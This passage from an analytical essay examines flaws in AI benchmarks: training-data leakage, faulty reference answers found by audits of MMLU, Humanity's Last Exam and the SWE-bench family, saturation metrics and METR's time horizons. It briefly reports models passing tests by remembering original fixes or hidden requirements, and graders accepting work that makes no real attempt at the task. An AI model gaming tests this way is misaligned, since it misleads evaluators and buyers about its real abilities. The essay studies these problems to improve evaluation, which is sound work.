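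None of this shows how the model learned the rules. The test files may have been in its training data. It may also have been trained on the tasks by trial and error, in which case it could have learned the rules from which attempts passed and failed, without being shown them. Either way, its score on those tasks would be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

Qin and colleagues conclude that leakage is getting worse, but four base models tested at one time can't establish a trend. The comparison between Kimi K3 and its successor covers only one developer.

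### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is a marker string, a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. It works only if developers filter for it and everyone who copies the items also copies the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, carried such a string, but OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of it had got into the training data.

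Encryption stops automatic collection of the files. OpenAI recommends password protection alongside strict filtering for marker strings. Unlocking a file takes an honest evaluator almost no effort, but the protection fails if anyone posts the unlocked questions. GPQA's makers released it in a password-protected archive with a marker string inside, and ERNIE still reproduced a third of it. The other three base models reproduced none, so the precautions may have helped developers who wanted to keep the test out of their training data.

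Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a stronger form of encoding. They would publish the internal state that a model builds when it reads a question, instead of the question itself. A model could answer from that state, but training on the question would require its text. Even after compression, the files would take about 350 megabytes per 100,000 tokens, or 3.7 gigabytes for MMLU. Each tested model would also need a way to translate the internal state of the model that encoded the questions. Attackers might manage to reconstruct the text, and conversations with several turns would need a modified method. Outsiders also couldn't read the questions, so they would have trouble finding errors like the one that caused Peter's "$7.00" to be marked wrong.

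Keeping the items private is simpler, but it makes independent checks harder and still exposes the items to whoever hosts the tested model. Private items can also be expensive to obtain, which keeps the tests small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of only ten tasks, built from software licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, with eight attempts per task. If the model's success rates on such tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Private test sets also have not generally been slower to reach saturation than public ones.

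Some benchmarks renew their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so an evaluator can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. The dates also help to detect leakage. In LiveCodeBench's tests, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that one contest site published after September 2023, when the models came out, than on its earlier problems. LiveBench adds questions based on recent sources such as competitions, research papers and news articles.

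Renewing test questions takes continuous work. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that it makes scores from different periods hard to compare and that the new questions soon end up in training data too. Renewal can also leave few usable questions for the newest models. If a source supplies 40 problems a month, an evaluator has only 80 clean ones for a model whose training ended two months ago, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. New contest problems also resemble old ones, so renewal does little to stop developers from tuning models towards that kind of problem.

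Writing new tasks avoids dependence on material that is already public. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote all of its tasks from scratch, never submitted the solutions to the real projects, and ran the agents without internet access. DeepSWE came out in late May 2026, as VentureBeat reported in *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. But by the autumn, two models were scoring 13 to 16 points higher on its original tasks than on the modified ones. If that gap comes from leakage or tuning, the tasks lost part of their value within about five months.

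Good new tasks also take a lot of work to write. Cognition reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the maintainers who wrote its programming tasks spent more than 40 hours on each. At that rate, writing the 969 items that Miller's formula can require to detect a 3-point gap would take about 20 years of full-time work.

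## Audits of individual benchmarks

New tasks can contain mistakes even when they are made carefully. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review each. The developers still had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks. An audit may find mistakes that a benchmark's developers missed. In an audit, people or models go back over each item and check the question, the reference answer and the grader.

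### Wrong answers in MMLU

MMLU's questions came from free online sources, and its makers left few records of how they collected them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts first checked whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option was the reference answer.

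Some faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, the end of a long question sometimes appeared as option A, and option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Other faults are harder to explain, such as a logic question that treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

More than 9% of the 5,700 sampled questions had a fault. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower, at 6.49%, presumably because the subjects differ in size and the worst ones tend to be small. In virology, the worst subject, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong reference answer. The fault rate depends somewhat on who checks the questions. When three experts checked the same questions, their agreement on which were faulty, measured by kappa, was 1.0 in formal logic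 but 0.67 in virology.

Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, and between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. Llama 3.1 405B's rise from 16th place to first is weaker evidence of how much the errors matter than Gema and colleagues suggest, because the 16th place was in a longer list of models, and the first place was among ten and shared with three others. The leaders were also only one question ahead of the next group, with 40 correct answers (93%) to 39 (91%) on the 43 sampled questions without errors.

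Faulty questions can't explain another of the changes, the fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43% when only sound questions counted. Even if GPT-4 had been marked correct on every faulty question, about 84% of the questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop, far more than in virology. Something else, perhaps the answer format, probably differed between the two runs.

Models sometimes did as well on the faulty law and logic questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answers, since reasoning shouldn't lead to a wrong one. That seems right for questions with a wrong reference answer, but it is less convincing for the law questions, where a common fault is leaving out which country's law applies. A model that assumes US law applies can still work out the expected answer.

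### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a harder exam after MMLU became too easy for models. They tested candidate questions on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, and kept those the models failed. According to Scale AI, 13,000 questions then went to expert reviewers, and 3,000 made it into the first public release. The exam now has 2,500.

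Keeping only the questions that models fail also favours questions with wrong reference answers. If a model solves a sound question, the makers discard the question. If it solves a question with a wrong reference answer, it appears to fail, and the question stays. Suppose a share *e* of the candidates have wrong reference answers, the models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, and they never happen to give the same wrong answer as the reference. Among the questions that remain,

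share with wrong answers = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and the models' answers never match those keys. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions and the benchmark keeps only the questions they fail, 21% of the questions it keeps will have wrong keys. If the models solve 90%, the share rises to 34%. The reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

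In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

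One disputed question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. Scientists have made only about five atoms of it, and chemists predict that it would be a solid and might not behave like a noble gas, so it's doubtful that oganesson should count.

HLE's makers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. They found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%, which rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between the two reviews therefore seems to come from the counting rule. They also argue that disagreement is normal on difficult questions, as it is among doctors discussing complex cases. That is a reasonable point about experts but a weak defense of the questions, because HLE's own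 instructions asked for questions with a single, objectively correct answer.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts checked each question, several models attempted it eight times, and the team's experts at Alibaba made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain.

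Ten of the team's 19 types of defect concern the written explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it doesn't follow that three quarters of HLE's answers are wrong. The models' results are better evidence of how many items had a wrong question or answer. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the items with such an error. If their scores changed only on those items, roughly a quarter of the items had one. The gains may be somewhat too large, though, because the team used models' answers to help find errors, and a mistake that several models share could look like a mistake in the exam.

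HLE's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and the set makes up a tenth of the company's overall index. A judge model compares each response with the reference answer, so the judge's errors add to any that remain in the questions. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 2 points with 2,500, a small loss of precision if the refined set avoids many of the original's wrong answers.

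### How a repository fix becomes a task

Programming benchmarks use tests in place of reference answers, and the tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is built from an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the change a programmer made to resolve it. The model receives the text of the issue and the project as it was before the change, and must write its own change without seeing the tests.

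Some of the tests fail on the old version of the project and pass once the issue is fixed. The others pass both before and after, and check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. But the programmers who wrote the tests were checking one particular change, and had no reason to make sure the tests would accept other correct solutions.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* described several faults in the original SWE-bench, including set-up problems that made tests fail regardless of the solution. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Some of these still don't run reliably everywhere. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 of the 500, and OpenAI used only 477 for GPT-5, so published scores aren't all based on exactly the same tasks.

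### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% between the summer of 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI investigated how far flaws in the benchmark explained the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 59.4% of these tasks so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

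That figure is easy to misread as a verdict on the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If nobody can solve those 82, and a perfect model solves all the others, its score is

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

which was less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

The tests were too strict in 49 of the 82 tasks. For example, one issue reports that a tool for drawing diagrams of programs ignores type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable holds. The original programmer solved this with a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so a working solution fails if it gives its function a different one.

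In another 26 tasks, the tests covered things that the description left out. In one of them, a programmer had fixed three issues with the same mathematical function in a single change. The task describes only one issue, a missing solution at zero, but the tests check all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the described issue but fail because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

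Models can score above 83.6%, because they sometimes pass tests that seem unfair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software might have added such a parameter, and it had. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score improved over those six months. OpenAI didn't show that memory explains all 31, but a test with a hidden requirement favours a model that remembers the original change over one that writes an equally good fix from scratch.

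To check more widely whether models had memorized the benchmark's tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a judge model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID number alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

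The audit covered tasks that a model often failed, so it was better suited to finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a search for tests that accept bad work, which involved strengthening the tests for 251 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected changes that the old ones had accepted. In a sample of 100 such changes, 46% had basic errors of logic and 29% fixed only part of the problem. Some graders also pass work that makes no real attempt at the task. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this can invalidate a score and disadvantage models that follow the task's intent.

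### SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. OpenAI's main reason was that it had found fewer and milder cases of leakage there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. CAIS also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard.

The next day, an outside auditor objected that SWE-Bench Pro was much worse than the benchmark it was supposed to replace. The auditor had used Claude to check 100 random tasks, and the most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested function. In one task, a correct function fails because the tests require a bug. They expect the answer "false" when the function checks whether the number 3 is absent from a list that contains 5, 3.14159 and 4.

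When the start-up Datacurve released DeepSWE in May 2026, it also published a comparison with SWE-Bench Pro. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, and asked a judge model whether each attempt had really solved the problem. Noqta (2026) gives the number of attempts reviewed:

| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts reviewed | 789 | 735 |
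| Wrong solutions that the tests accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct solutions that the tests rejected | 24.0% | 1.1% |

VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, and that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. These figures are consistent only if both percentages are shares of all attempts. If 24% were the share of correct solutions rejected and 8.5% the share of wrong solutions accepted, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%.

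Of every 100 attempts, 8.5 passed the tests despite being incorrect, and 24 failed despite being correct. If 50 of them passed, then 65.5 were correct (50 − 8.5 + 24), and the tests rejected 37% of those. At any pass rate, these errors would make the average score about 15.5 points too low.

Both figures are much less certain than they would be with 789 independent attempts. One bad test can invalidate the results of all 30 attempts at a task, so the effective sample is closer to 30 observations. If the tests for each task were either always right or always wrong, the combined error rate of 32.5% would have a margin of about 17 percentage points either way. Even the lower end would be far above DeepSWE's rate. The judge model is a bigger concern, because it assigned the verdicts instead of people, and any mistake it made counts as a mistake by the tests.

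Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since the comparison made its product look better. Scale AI has interests too, because it sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. But Datacurve published its tasks, the models' attempts and the harness, so others can check the result.

DeepSWE has some clear design advantages. Epoch AI notes that each task has hand-written tests that check what the program does without requiring a particular solution. The tasks are also much larger, with reference solutions that add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. Models' scores span 70 points on DeepSWE and about 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve takes the wider spread as a sign that DeepSWE reveals real differences between models, but harder tasks could also spread the scores even if the grading were no better. DeepSWE contains no C++ or Java and relatively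 little work on finding faults or reorganising existing code, so a buyer who needs those things would learn less from it.

Within days of the benchmark's release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution against the tests for its own task. This required no model and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed, and Kim traced the problem to a software component missing from the set-up. On the second run, four still failed, and they failed again when run alone. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests gave inconsistent results, or the software environment had changed since release.

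Four bad tasks out of 113 are consistent with Datacurve's low error rates. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four about 29% of the time, and a task with a faulty reference solution may still grade other solutions correctly. Kim also criticised Datacurve's claim that its simple harness matched or beat the developers' own harnesses, because the claim rested on ten tasks and one run of each combination.

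Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), released in June, removed tests with inconsistent results, fixed problems caused by changes in other software, and moved grading into a separate container. Most scores moved by a few points and the order at the top stayed the same, although Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 9 points. The faults in the first version thus seem to have had little effect on comparisons between the leading models.

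### Engineers and agents check the same tasks

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 tasks, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups of auditors then examined those 286. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task:

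| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share where weak tests were the most common problem | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the cases the agents flagged, so the two groups agreed more on whether something was wrong than on what was wrong. OpenAI considers the agents conservative because they found the same broad problems but missed some that the engineers saw. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little. Noticing these requires thinking of a wrong solution that would pass, and the agents may be worse at that than at explaining why a particular attempt failed.

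The engineers may also have been too strict. They formed their own view before they read the agents' analysis, but every task they saw had already raised suspicion. An auditor who expects faults could find more of them. Including a few sound tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a good task broken.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though about 30% of the tasks were broken. At 80.3%, one model passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the agents' count, and 482 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these probably had weak tests, while in others the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. Broken tasks here could raise a score as well as lower it, unlike the 82 tasks in the earlier audit.

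OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it. It now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Artificial Analysis no longer uses SWE-Bench Pro, and its index measures coding with FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Items that nobody examined

An audit can't establish the error rate among unexamined items unless the auditors chose their sample at random. Gema and colleagues sampled at random within each subject, so they could estimate a rate for all of MMLU from 5,700 questions. FutureHouse's figure covers chemistry and biology, and applying it to HLE's mathematics questions, where experts can check an answer by working through a proof, would be a guess.

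OpenAI's two audits concentrated on suspicious tasks. This is an efficient way to find faults, but it left 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 445 in SWE-Bench Pro without a close review. Because o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their tests can't reject every solution, but they could easily accept wrong ones, which would help to explain why a model solves these tasks so often.

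Reviewing a random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would give a better estimate of how many are broken. If engineers reviewed 60 and found them all sound, they could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the 445, or about 22 tasks, were broken. At five reviews per task, that would take 300 reviews, compared with the 1,430 that OpenAI's engineers had already done on the flagged tasks.

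## Saturation: what leaderboard histories show

Even a benchmark without errors stops separating the best models once they can do nearly everything in it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score the benchmark allows. They call it stagnation when the scores are close but well below that maximum. In their data, the five best models on LiveBench scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of one another.

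Stagnation can end when models improve. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models' scores had clustered below the maximum until a breakthrough in model design.

Reaching human level is different from both. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty exceptional mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams for 4.5 hours on 23 questions from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team but not the teams' combined score, so whether it had reached human level depends on which score is used as the human baseline. FrontierMath was far from saturated in any case, since the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%.

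### How quickly scores have risen

These are the best scores on three benchmarks at different times:

| Benchmark | First figure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40.7% at the end of the year | 94% by September |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% at the end of the year | 85.4% in June, on the revised version |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% at release in 2023 | 87.7% | 96.3% |

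Epoch AI collected the earlier figures in the first two rows to check forecasts for 2025. The 94% comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025, Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. Models also exceeded Todd's forecast on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. Todd had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

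FrontierMath has 350 problems in four tiers of difficulty, but its usual score covers only the 300 in the first three, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). If the 94% is based on those 300, the model failed 18 problems. Another model would have to solve 10 of those 18, and all the problems the first model solved, before an ordinary unpaired comparison could show that it was better. The usual score excludes the 50 hardest problems, so 94% doesn't mean that models have solved nearly all of FrontierMath.

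Scores also rise more slowly near the top, even if models keep improving at the same rate. On the S-shaped curve from item response theory, equal steps in ability might take a model from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A 23-point gain in one year and a 3-point gain in a later year could therefore reflect the same amount of progress.

### Why the ceiling is below 100%

Wrong reference answers lower a test's ceiling, as broken tasks do in SWE-bench Verified. If 50 of a test's 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a model can score above 95% only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

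These items can reverse a ranking when scores are near the ceiling. Suppose model A solves all 950 sound items and scores 95%. Model B solves only 935 of them but has memorised 25 of the wrong answers, so it scores 96%. When models scored 60%, a few dozen bad items would rarely have decided which came first.

The ceiling is hard to find without an audit. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score any model has achieved in its place. This is practical, but it puts the best model at the ceiling by definition, whether its score is 99% or 40%.

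### The saturation index

To measure how closely the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from a leaderboard's best score s₁, its fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

1. Replace n with a smaller "effective" number of items, which by default is √n.
2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between the two scores, SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n).
3. Divide the gap by the standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
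4. Calculate the index, e^(−R²).

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.9 or above very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and below 0.01 very low.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 92%. The result depends on the first step:

| Items counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Saturation |
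|---|---|---|---|---|
| √1,000, or about 32 | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 | High |
| All 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.73 | 0.0006 | Very low |

A 3-point gap is statistically significant when all the items are counted, but looks like noise under the default, which replaces the number of items with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full numbers the largest would hardly ever count as saturated. Some allowance for extra noise is reasonable, but the square root multiplies the standard error on a 1,000-item test by 5.6. If typical pipelines understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%, as estimated, the multiplier should be only 1.7 to 2.5, which puts the index in this example between about 0.07 and 0.3.

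The paper works through five benchmarks with the default setting. Repeating the calculation with the full number of items gives quite different values:

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Default index | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
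| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The saturation labels also need careful interpretation. The top five models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems, which isn't statistically significant even with all 500 items counted. Yet its index of 0.14 counts as "low" saturation. The usual significance threshold corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so across most of the "low" range, the first and fifth models are statistically tied.

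### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which they drew from developers' reports between 2022 and 2025. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 rated very high. The count depends heavily on the default setting. When they used the full number of items instead, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

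The index also can't separate saturation from stagnation, because it ignores how far the scores are from 100%. For example, the top five GPQA Diamond scores in the paper ran from 82.9% to 87.7%. With the test's 198 items, that gives an index of 0.88, which counts as high saturation. (The paper lists 564 items, which would give 0.80.) The best score has since risen by almost 9 points, which shows that a benchmark can still measure newer models when its current leaders are tied.

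Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% had a high or very high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties. The selection criteria may hide part of the effect, because only benchmarks with a fairly current leaderboard were included, and people often stop updating a leaderboard once all the models score near the maximum.

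The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items. Scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.93 on a test with 100 items and 0.48 on one with 10,000, even if the models are equally far apart in ability. Larger tests do separate models better, but the regression isn't independent evidence of that.

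Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, had gone years without becoming saturated. This seems plausible, since experts can write harder questions than crowd workers. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were also older on average, and the paper's evidence that expert authorship matters apart from age comes mostly from comparing examples.

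The best-known finding is that private test sets gave no protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support a general conclusion. If privacy made no difference and 29 of the 60 were saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. Even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in a simple count. The finding is a good reason not to assume that secrecy prevents ties, since ties can occur without leakage if all the leading models learn to do the task. It is weak evidence on whether secrecy prevents leakage, which is the main reason for keeping a test private.

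### What a saturated benchmark still measures

If a benchmark is valid and its reference answers are correct, a tie near the top is good news because it means several models can do the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept this, and object only when the test is too small or too narrow to detect real differences between the tied models.

Such a benchmark also has practical uses, although it can no longer help someone choose between the leading models. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run can test it on GSM8K again, and a fall from 95% to 80% would show that the compression had damaged its arithmetic. A buyer choosing among small models may find that their scores still differ widely, since the index considers only the five best models.

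Akhtar and Reuel consider a saturated benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it makes a question about models' abilities look settled. BBQ could become such a benchmark. If every model scored 99% on it, readers might conclude that bias was no longer a problem, when the scores might mostly reflect better reasoning.

### Harder, fresher and stricter tests

Benchmark designers usually respond to saturation by writing harder items, which works, but perhaps not for long. FrontierMath's problems can take specialists hours or days, yet its usual set lasted only about two years. Epoch AI has since introduced FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems that mathematicians haven't solved. Models can't have memorised the solutions, and there are no reference answers that could be wrong. However, a score of zero gives very little information about how close a model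 came, and each problem stops being open once somebody solves it.

Renewing the items deals with leakage better than with saturation. LiveBench regularly adds new questions, yet it has the highest index of the five worked cases, and its full set of items still doesn't clearly separate the top models. New questions of the same difficulty can't separate models that are equally good at answering them. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless recommend regular updates, citing Dynabench, whose makers keep collecting questions designed so that current models will get them wrong. Dynabench is a sensible example, but it isn't among the 60 benchmarks, so the study didn't test the recommendation.

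A consistency requirement like the one in *Humanity's First Exam* can keep old items useful for longer. But it can't separate models that answer every item correctly every time, and it requires many more runs.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines several benchmarks, so it can keep distinguishing between models after some of its components saturate. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. In version 5, a 10-point gain on the refined Humanity's Last Exam raises the index by one point.

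Saturated benchmarks still dilute an index. If an index averages ten benchmarks equally, and two models tie at 95% on five of them but differ by 20 points on each of the others, the index shows a gap of only 10 points. Artificial Analysis can widen the gap again by replacing saturated benchmarks, but then scores from version 5 aren't comparable with scores from version 4 unless somebody reruns the older models on the new tests. Statistical scales like the Epoch Capabilities Index avoid most of this problem by linking tests through the models scored on more than one of them.

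An index also depends on a supply of good benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can create meaningful benchmarks for the best models. Choosing an index's components and weights is partly a judgement about what matters, so a buyer who only needs a coding model would do better to look at the coding results.

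### METR's time horizon

A percentage score can't exceed 100, but there is no upper limit to how long a task can take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR researchers, therefore introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, and usually works several times faster than the person.

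METR first estimates how long each task takes people. For most tasks it pays professionals to attempt them, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then makes six attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

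t = 2^(α/β)

With t in minutes, α = 4.74 and β = 0.6 give a horizon of about 4 hours. The same model would have a 77% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on eight-hour ones. A user who needs an 80% success rate could rely on it only for tasks of up to about 48 minutes.

The curve averages over tasks, and success rates on individual tasks differ a lot. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

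### How uncertain the horizons are

The human times are one source of error. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measurement. METR thinks the measured times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than someone who does that job every day. But the measured times include only successful attempts, which could make them too short by leaving out people who struggled and failed.

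ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10%, as expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect their growth rate. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

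Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When they estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them to human time, the result looked almost identical to METR's graph after rescaling. So the graph may be a good record of progress even where its hours and minutes are misleading.

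The method may not suit other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which human completion time poorly predicted models' success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Has METR's task set run out?

The task set METR used until the spring of 2026 had saturated, at least for the best models. METR (2026) acknowledged in February that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. An expanded set had come out in January, but its longest tasks took only about 30 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) described the set as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

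The estimates become unreliable because a strong model passes most of even the longest tasks, so the 50% point falls at task lengths with few or no examples. Suppose a model succeeds at 70% of 16-hour tasks. The curve puts its horizon at about 43 hours if β = 0.6, but at about 70 hours if β = 0.4 and 33 hours if β = 0.8. Small choices in the analysis therefore have large effects. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

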